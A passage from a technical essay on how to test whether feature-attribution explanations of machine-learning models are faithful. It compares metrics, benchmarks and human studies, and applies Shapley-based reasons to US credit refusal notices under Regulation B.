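To test attributions this way, the tester usually selects the k features with the highest values, so the result also depends on k. Redundant features also cause a problem. Suppose a patient has both symptoms in the model that gives 5 points for at least one, and the explanation names only the fever. Keeping only the fever leaves the score at 5, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible result. Removing the fever also leaves the score at 5, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible result. The results differ because the fever is enough for the score but not necessary for it, and the explanation leaves unclear which of these was meant.

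### Opposite rankings from the same model

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations of one prediction in opposite orders. Their example has four features, all present in the input, and these scores:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
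| All except 1 | 8 |
| All except 2 | 17 |
| All except 3 | 18 |
| All except 4 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| One or none | 0 |

Explanation A gives features 1 to 4 the values 12, 3, 2 and 1, which are exactly how much the score falls when each feature is removed. Explanation B gives them 2, 4, 3 and 1, and explanation C gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3. With k = 2, A selects features 1 and 2, B selects 2 and 3, and C selects 3 and 4. The infidelity calculation here removes one feature at a time. The same scores also determine the deletion and insertion results, which Shanklin and colleagues leave out of this example.

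| Test | Good scores are | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | low | 0 | 25.5 | 28 | A |
| Sufficiency | low | 19 | 13 | 14 | B |
| Comprehensiveness | high | 14 | 15 | 19 | C |
| Deletion | low | 14 | 22 | 19 | A |
| Insertion | high | 40 | 46 | 43 | B |

Removing feature 1 alone lowers the model's score by 12 points. A is correct about this and C isn't. But C does better on comprehensiveness, which is measured by removing two features together, because the score falls to 1 without features 3 and 4 and only to 6 without features 1 and 2. The model isn't obviously odd, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

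Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement because explanations can be meant to show different things. A list of features could be meant to show which features the prediction needs or which are enough to produce it. Attributions could be meant to predict changes in the output or only to rank features. On this view the tests measure different properties, so averaging their results would not give a better estimate of any one of them. That seems right for the example above, where the rankings conflict even though every number is exact.

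### Removing features and retraining

When a model does worse on altered inputs, the cause could be the missing information or just that the inputs are unlike its training data. According to Picard and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 and proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes attributions for every case, replaces the top-ranked features in the training and test data, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy counts in the explanation's favor, because it shows that the removed features carried information that the new model could not find elsewhere.

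However, retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. In the earlier example, the model reads x₁ and ignores its exact copy x₂, so an explanation that credits only x₁ is correct. After the tester removes x₁, the retrained model reads x₂ and predicts as well as before, which gives the correct explanation the worst possible score. ROAR measures something closer to the information in the data, which may suit a scientist but does not suit someone debugging a program.

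The gaps can also reveal the correct label. If a method tends to remove the upper half of dog pictures and the lower half of cat pictures, the new network can learn to tell dogs from cats by the position of the gap. Its accuracy then stays high, so the method scores badly even if it picked the right regions.

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed "sanity checks" in 2018. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. Another trains a network on randomly assigned labels. If the heatmap hardly changes, it probably depends more on the picture than on what the network learned. According to Picard and colleagues, these checks identified methods with this problem.

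Passing this test is a minimum requirement. A method that scrambled the weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did. A correct method can also appear to fail. If the image is a white digit on a black background and the reference is black, Integrated Gradients should give every black pixel 0 whatever the weights are. The heatmaps for a trained and a random network will then share the outline of the digit, and a comparison based on visual similarity may count this against the method.

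### Models built with a known answer

Researchers can also write a model by hand, so that they know what it does, and check whether a method's explanation matches. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides datasets and models for this purpose, paired to work like unit tests for software. When a method fails on one of these models, the tester can see what went wrong.

Even a "known" correct answer depends on a convention. *XAI-Units* defines its correct attributions relative to a chosen reference. For the sickness score, the formula 5F + 5C − 8FC doesn't determine how to divide the −8 between F and C. Most conventions agree on models without interactions once the reference is fixed, so these models are the clearest test cases, but they are also the least like the models that people need explained.

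Cases with known answers can also show whether the tests themselves work. Selbæk and Hammer cite a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in which several measures of faithfulness failed to produce the correct scores even on transparent models.

### Rebuilding the predictions

Selbæk and Hammer propose a different test. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, the explanation alone should be enough to reconstruct the model's predictions. They turn the explanation into a predictor, apply it to cases that weren't used to produce the explanation, and measure how closely its predictions match the model's.

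The simplest explanation to convert is **partial dependence**, from Friedman's 2001 article. The partial dependence of feature j at the value v is the average output when we set feature j to v for everyone and leave the other features as they are:

PDⱼ(v) = E[f(v, X₋ⱼ)]

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the features except j. Plotting this for every v gives a curve for the feature. To rebuild a prediction, we start from the average output and add each curve's distance from that average at the person's own value:

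g(x) = E[f(X)] + Σ (PDⱼ(xⱼ) − E[f(X)])

With the four kinds of patient equally common, the average sickness score is 3. Fever and cough each have a partial dependence of 3.5 when present and 2.5 when absent. The rebuilt score is therefore 4 for a patient with both symptoms, 3 for a patient with one and 2 for a patient with neither. The measure of fit is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the model's outputs. It equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a predictor that always gives the average. Here it is 1 − 4/4.5, or about 0.11.

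These are also the predictions of the best additive model from earlier. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves always gives the additive function with the lowest mean squared error. The proof splits the model into a constant, main effects and interactions. With independent features, every interaction term averages to zero when we fix any single feature. No function of one feature can then reduce the error that the interactions cause, so the best additive function keeps the constant and the main effects and drops the interactions. Each main effect is a partial dependence curve minus the model's average prediction.

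SHAP and LIME produce numbers for single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer add a step that turns them into a curve for each feature. They sort the training cases into 20 groups by the feature's value, average its attributions in each group and join the averages. For LIME, they first multiply each local slope by the feature's distance from its mean. Adding up a case's SHAP values would not be a useful test, because completeness fixes only their total, and invented values could have the same total.

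The averaging discards differences between cases. With marginal removal, fever gets −0.5 for the patient with both symptoms and +1.5 for one with only a fever, so its curve is +0.5 for anyone with a fever. For the patient with both symptoms, the SHAP values give exactly 2, but the curves give 4. The test therefore scores a summary of many local explanations, not the explanation one patient would receive.

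### Results on real and synthetic data

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets and four kinds of model. They tested partial dependence, SHAP, LIME and accumulated local effects (ALE), which adds up the changes in the model's predictions across narrow ranges of a feature, using only the cases in each range. They scored the curves first unchanged, then with each curve weighted by a regression. As a control, they applied the same grouping to the model's predictions without using any explanation method.

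| Source of the curves | R², curves simply added | R², curves reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Model's predictions, no explanation | – | 0.781 |

SHAP did better than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets. Reweighting cut its lead from 0.096 to 0.018, which suggests that the other curves had roughly the right shapes but the wrong scale. The control came within about 0.04 of SHAP, and LIME did worse than the control, although Selbæk and Hammer write that the control lost to every method.

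Five of the nine synthetic designs had independent features, and partial dependence scored best in all five, as the theorem predicts, though only by 0.005 on average. SHAP's lead on real data therefore seems to come from dependence between features, which makes partial dependence average over unrealistic combinations. In the design with correlations of 0.85, reweighting improved the partial dependence score by 59% for a neural network and by 4% for a random forest. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that the forest's outputs stay within a sensible range on unrealistic inputs while the network's don't, but they didn't test this.

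They also left out one dataset on which partial dependence failed so badly for one model that the failure dominated the averages. They acknowledge that the omission removed evidence for their own account.

All the converted explanations are additive, so reporting an interaction doesn't raise an explanation's score, even if it describes the −8 perfectly. A low score can mean that the explanation is poor or that no sum of curves could describe the model, and when features are dependent, the theorem no longer gives the best achievable score. Two-feature curves could extend the test, but someone would have to choose which pairs to include.

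### Damaged explanations

A test of explanations should at least score an intact explanation better than a damaged one. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise to each curve, at multiples of that curve's own spread, or by shuffling each curve's effects among the values of its feature. They then counted how often each of six measures gave the intact version the better score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

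| Measure | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 34% | 28% |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of features and checks whether the drop in the model's output correlates with the sum of those features' attributions. It did as well as the new test, and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim to have found a better measure.

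Infidelity usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. The researchers attributed this to the metric's dependence on the size of attributions, which shuffling preserves. The units may also matter, since they tested infidelity with small random nudges to the input. If a model is 3a and a = 10, the contribution of a relative to zero is 30. A nudge of 0.1 changes the output by 0.3, but the formula multiplies 30 by 0.1 and predicts a change of 3. The test suits slopes, which here would be 3, so a correct contribution can get a terrible score.

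Sparseness and complexity measure how much an explanation concentrates on a few features. Noise can improve both scores by inflating one feature's effect. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often list them next to measures of faithfulness, so a reader could easily mistake a better score for a better explanation.

A good result in this table is weaker evidence than it appears. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It detects jagged, noisy curves, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. Selbæk and Hammer point out that damaging the curves may favour tests that work on curves. The failures are stronger evidence, because a measure that scores a shuffled explanation above the original can't reliably measure faithfulness.

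### Recent benchmarks

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on models that combine a document's text, layout and image, using eight datasets and 17 measures. Occlusion, which replaces one part of the input at a time, scored as the most faithful overall. The tests may favor it, because many tests of faithfulness also replace parts of the input. Saifullah and colleagues also judged a version of the infidelity measure with noisy replacements to be unreliable, which adds to the evidence against infidelity.

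For image classifiers, Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, examined newer versions of Integrated Gradients that use generative models to find a curved path from the reference to the picture. Those methods had changed both the path and the reference, so nobody could tell which change had helped. When Kavak and Wachinger straightened the path but kept the same endpoints, the scores stayed the same or improved. Their simple alternative, which averages straight paths from several images of random noise, ranked first of 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two.

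They also found that the path-finder in DiffIG, one of the rival methods, was trained on the same insertion and deletion measure that DiffIG's developers used to evaluate it, so a high score shows mainly that the training worked. But the guidance from that measure made little difference, since DiffIG kept 96 to 99% of its best score with it switched off.

Work on language models relies on similar tests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduced a method that accounts for how earlier generated words influence later ones. It beat a simpler way of combining attributions in all 40 comparisons. These came from two models with 8 billion parameters, two datasets, two removal measures and five underlying methods, so they are far from 40 independent confirmations. They also share whatever faults removal tests have.

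*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP values of 116 features inside a language model with the effects of strengthening or weakening those features. The size of the SHAP values had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects. Their direction had no reliable relationship with the direction of the effects, whereas the weights of a linear classifier had a correlation of 0.41 with that direction. Weights are slopes, so this fits the earlier point that credit relative to a reference doesn't show what changing a feature from its current value would do.

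Explanations that language models write in words are no easier to score. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures of faithfulness disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful in 48% of cases for one set of questions, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

### People as judges

Lundberg and Lee tested explanations against human judgement in 2017. Thirty people divided the credit for the sickness score, and another 52 divided the $5 among the three men in the earlier quiz example. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

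They assumed that good explanations match those of people who understand the model, so they tested how people divide credit, not whether explanations are faithful. The task also favoured complete methods, because participants had a total of 2 to divide, and leave-one-out's scores of −3 and −3 don't add up to it. Only the most common answer was reported, so readers can't tell how many people gave a different one.

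A more demanding test measures whether an explanation helps people predict the model's outputs, a property called simulatability. In the test *ConSim* (2025) describes, participants first learn about the task, then study examples of the model's predictions, with or without explanations, and finally predict its outputs on new cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this forward prediction from counterfactual simulation, where participants see one input with its output and explanation, then predict how a change to the input would affect the output.

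The result also depends on how the test changes the input. For the patient with both symptoms, attributions of −3 each give a correct prediction if the test removes one symptom but a wrong one if it removes both, while attributions of +1 each are wrong for one symptom and correct for both.

When participants are asked to predict a model's answer, their own knowledge of the subject can distort their scores. In a study of bird photographs, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counted an answer as successful if it matched the model's class, even when the model had the wrong bird, so a participant could name the right species and fail. When the model is usually right, a knowledgeable participant can score well without looking at the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) deals with this by having users make predictions before and after they see the explanations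 and measuring the improvement.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and researchers increasingly use language models as the predictors. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict without using the explanation, for instance by working out the answer themselves. It also cites experiments by Hong and Roth in which a model's written reasoning helped with prediction much more than feature attributions put into words did. Written reasoning may help because it reflects how the model reached its answer or because it contains useful hints about the task, and prediction accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

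## Matching a method to a question

Many of the conflicts between methods, and between tests, go away once someone says exactly what they want to know about the model. Here are four common questions and what each one calls for:

| Question | Comparison | Value function or query | Axioms that matter | Test that would expose a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does credit for this prediction divide, relative to a typical case? | this case against a set of typical cases | Shapley values with marginal removal | completeness, symmetry, consistency | draw the typical cases again and see whether the ranking changes |
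| What would a small change in the input do? | this input against nearby ones | run the model on the changed input, or take the slope | implementation invariance, not completeness | compare the predicted change with the actual one |
| Which features does the model use at all? | inputs that differ in one feature | search for a pair with different outputs | an unused feature gets 0 | plant a clue that the model is known to use |
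| What do the data say about the outcome? | the outcome's probability with and without knowledge of the feature | conditional removal or retraining | completeness, if the shares must add up | check the probabilities against outcomes in new cases |

For the patient with both symptoms, the answer to the credit question is −0.5 per symptom, as found earlier, but the user still has to decide who counts as typical.

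Bilodeau and colleagues advise running the model directly, which is hard to improve on when the question is about a small change. A slope only estimates the effect of that change, and one more run will show whether the estimate holds.

Two inputs that differ only in one feature can prove that a model uses that feature. A patient with no cough scores 0 without a fever and 5 with one, so the model uses fever. Proving that a model ignores a feature is harder, because a sample of pairs can miss the cases where the feature matters, and a Shapley value can be 0 when effects cancel. In a tree ensemble, a feature has no effect if no split uses it. For text models, Sarpong and Commey describe a test in which researchers add a known verbal clue to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top.

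The question about the data concerns the outcome, and the model is only a means of estimating it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example from lending. Suppose 10% of applicants with a certain credit record default, before we consider how they use credit cards and similar accounts. Once we learn how one of them uses these accounts, that applicant's probability of default rises to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81, measures the evidence that the new information adds.

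Like leave-one-out, this measure gives 0 to each of two identical columns, and averaging over orders again splits the evidence between them. Averaging over unknown features has to use probabilities rather than log-odds. If the log-odds of default are equally likely to be 0 or 4, their average is 2, but the average probability corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

Sudjianto and Burakov tested two ways of estimating this evidence on simulated records, for which they could compute the right answers. Training a second model on the outcomes without the feature gave typical errors of 0.15 to 0.21. Training the second model to predict the full model's probabilities instead gave errors of 0.09 to 0.18, but this method also reproduces any mistakes in the full model.

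### What US law requires of a lender

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a US lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant why, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. A written notice of refusal must give the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

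The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender can't leave out a principal reason. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

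The interpretation allows several methods for choosing the reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, using either the average for people at or slightly above the passing score or the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

These duties have survived recent changes to the rules. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its circulars on complex credit models, including CFPB (2023), which addressed whether lenders could rely on the reasons listed in the CFPB's sample forms when those reasons were inaccurate. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 ended liability under the Act for unintended discriminatory effects. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule left the notice requirements in place.

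The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Colorado will add its own requirements on January 1, 2027. Banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct errors, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

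### A bank's procedure and the test it implies

Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved profile, the reference, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their log-odds of default among factors. It treats closely related features, such as two counts of credit inquiries, as one factor. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons.

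In their example, which uses simulated data, a neural network rejects any applicant whose probability of default is above 25%. One applicant has a probability of 29.4% and the reference has 1.6%, a difference of 3.24 in log-odds. The length of the applicant's credit history accounts for 59% of that difference and recent inquiries for 36%, so a notice would list those two factors.

Shanklin and colleagues worked out which test of faithfulness this selection implies. The tester draws random groups of the applicant's factors using Kernel SHAP's weights and replaces their values with the reference's. For each group, the tester records how far the log-odds fall and what share of the notice's named factors the group contains. The notice's score is the correlation between that fall and that share. This score ranks notices of the same length exactly as the average Shapley value of their named factors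 does, so the bank's procedure always picks the highest-scoring notice. Whether the procedure is faithful therefore depends on whether this is the right test for a credit notice.

Their own example shows why someone might doubt it. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's credit limit) add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley values are 2 for history, 2 for utilization, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a two-reason notice lists late payments and inquiries. That notice scores 0.69 on the test, against 0.43 for one that lists history and utilization. Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check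 it.

### What the law settles

The notice lists factors without amounts, so choosing the right factors matters more than attributing precise amounts to them. The lender should rarely list more than four, and each must be a factor that it scored. This requirement counts against conditional Shapley values, which can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use.

The law also gives some support to using a reference near the cutoff. In Nair and colleagues' example, the applicant missed the cutoff by only 0.22 in log-odds, while the reference cleared it by 3.02, so about 93% of the difference that the procedure divides up comes from how far the reference was above the cutoff. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the cutoff because the notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should show the applicant where it fell short. The first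 of the CFPB's two example methods also compares the applicant with a reference near the cutoff. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, though their example doesn't use one.

For an additive scorecard, that CFPB method and the Shapley calculation are the same. Each factor has its own points, and its Shapley value is the difference between the applicant's points and the average among the passing applicants used as references. When factors interact, they no longer have separate points, and the interpretation has no rule for dividing their joint effect.

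### What it leaves open

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix the problem in the utilization example, but like leave-one-out, it would miss redundant factors, such as two that each trigger the same penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. In practice, listing more reasons can reduce the conflict, and a notice with room for four would include all the factors in their example. A lender could also check whether correcting any unlisted factor would reverse the refusal.

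The law also leaves open which passing applicants to use for comparison, and the choice can greatly affect the explanation. Sudjianto and Burakov explained 400 refusals in each of five simulations, comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They first drew those 50 at random, then chose the ones the model's trees treated as most similar to the applicant. Switching the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of the refusals, while replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%.

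The applicant below had used 53% of their credit limit and had a recent serious late payment. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

| Factor | Random passing applicants | Most similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards and similar accounts | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Three other factors together | −0.44 | +0.01 |
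| Total difference in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group had also used 53% of their limits on average, so card use explained almost none of the difference. Everyone in the similar group had a late payment on record, but they had used only 27% of their limits. The random group is closer to the wording of the CFPB's example, but the similar group may be more useful to an applicant who can pay down a balance but can't erase a late payment.

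The +0.40 for the age of the credit file comes from an interaction that the researchers built into the simulation, which makes older files riskier at high utilization. This applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. A notice that gave "age of credit file" as a reason would formally satisfy the rule, but almost anyone would take it to mean that the file was too new.

Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should be monotone in such features, so a longer history, for example, never raises the predicted risk. With a monotone model, having an older file than other people could not raise this applicant's predicted risk. On their data, the monotone network had a test AUC of 0.797, against 0.787 for an unconstrained one, so the constraint did not visibly reduce performance.

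### A checklist for reporting an explanation

Since a ranking can depend this much on the reference, readers need to know what it was. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The last column summarizes their sample report for a TreeSHAP explanation of a credit model.

| Purpose | Item | Sample report |
|---|---|---|
| Define the question | 1. Model and output | boosted trees; one applicant's probability of default |
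| | 2. Features, grouping and display | 14 columns of credit data |
| | 3. Reference | 1,000 cases from the training data |
| Define the method | 4. Value function | marginal removal |
| | 5. Path or sampling scheme | exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| | 6. Axioms | completeness, symmetry, dummy, linearity, missingness and consistency all hold |
| | 7. Approximation error and randomness | exact, so no sampling error |
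| Give the evidence | 8. Sanity check | passed: little similarity to attributions from a randomized model |
| | 9. Faithfulness and stability | infidelity of 0.012 with small random nudges |
| | 10. Known weaknesses | income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The sample is short enough that the checklist is not a burden, but some of the sample's entries should be stricter. The calculation in item 7 is exact only for those 1,000 reference cases, so the report should include how much the results vary between draws of reference cases. Measuring infidelity with small changes to the features suits slopes, so a report on Shapley values should measure it by replacing features with values from the reference cases. Item 9 also requires a measure of stability, which the sample omits.

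The checklist omits the decision that the explanation is meant to inform. Without knowing that decision, a reader can't judge whether the choices suit the purpose. A thousand typical borrowers are a sensible reference group for a bank that wants to understand its model, but applicants who narrowly passed would be a better one for a refusal notice.

If two methods use the same value function and reference but still disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise rerunning each with more computation to rule out approximation error.

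### When to fit a readable model instead

A lender can avoid the problem of dividing joint effects by using an additive model, which has no joint effects. Nair and colleagues point out that each factor's contribution is then the difference between two points on its curve, regardless of the order in which the factors are considered. The curves also show what a small change in a factor would do, and the model uses only factors that have a curve. The lender still has to choose a reference, because an applicant's distance from passing applicants depends on which passing applicants are used for comparison.

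Using a readable model works best when no one has chosen a model yet and the organization will have to answer for individual predictions. It doesn't help explain a decision that a complex model has already made. A readable model fitted afterwards might rely on different factors, and Regulation B requires the factors that the lender actually scored. For the question about the data, a readable model is a good start, but other models that predict equally well may show different patterns.

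Because the loss of accuracy varies so much between datasets, it is best to fit both models to one's own data, compare them on several random splits, and express the difference as a number of wrong decisions. Suppose a lender approves 80,000 people a year with either model, and 3.0% of them default under the complex model and 3.1% under the additive one. The additive model then leads to 80 more defaults a year. At $4,000 each, these would cost the lender $320,000, which it can compare with the cost of producing, checking and defending explanations of the complex model. A hospital would count missed diagnoses instead, and might accept far fewer of them. If the more accurate model changes from one split to the next, the data show no clear loss.

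A large gap is a reason to look for missing interactions before giving up on the readable model. For the noise-free sickness score, adding one term for fever and cough together closes the gap. A lender who also needed only one such term would have a single joint effect to divide and could explain it to the applicant in a sentence. If closing the gap takes many terms, the model stops being readable, and the lender has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the harder explanation.
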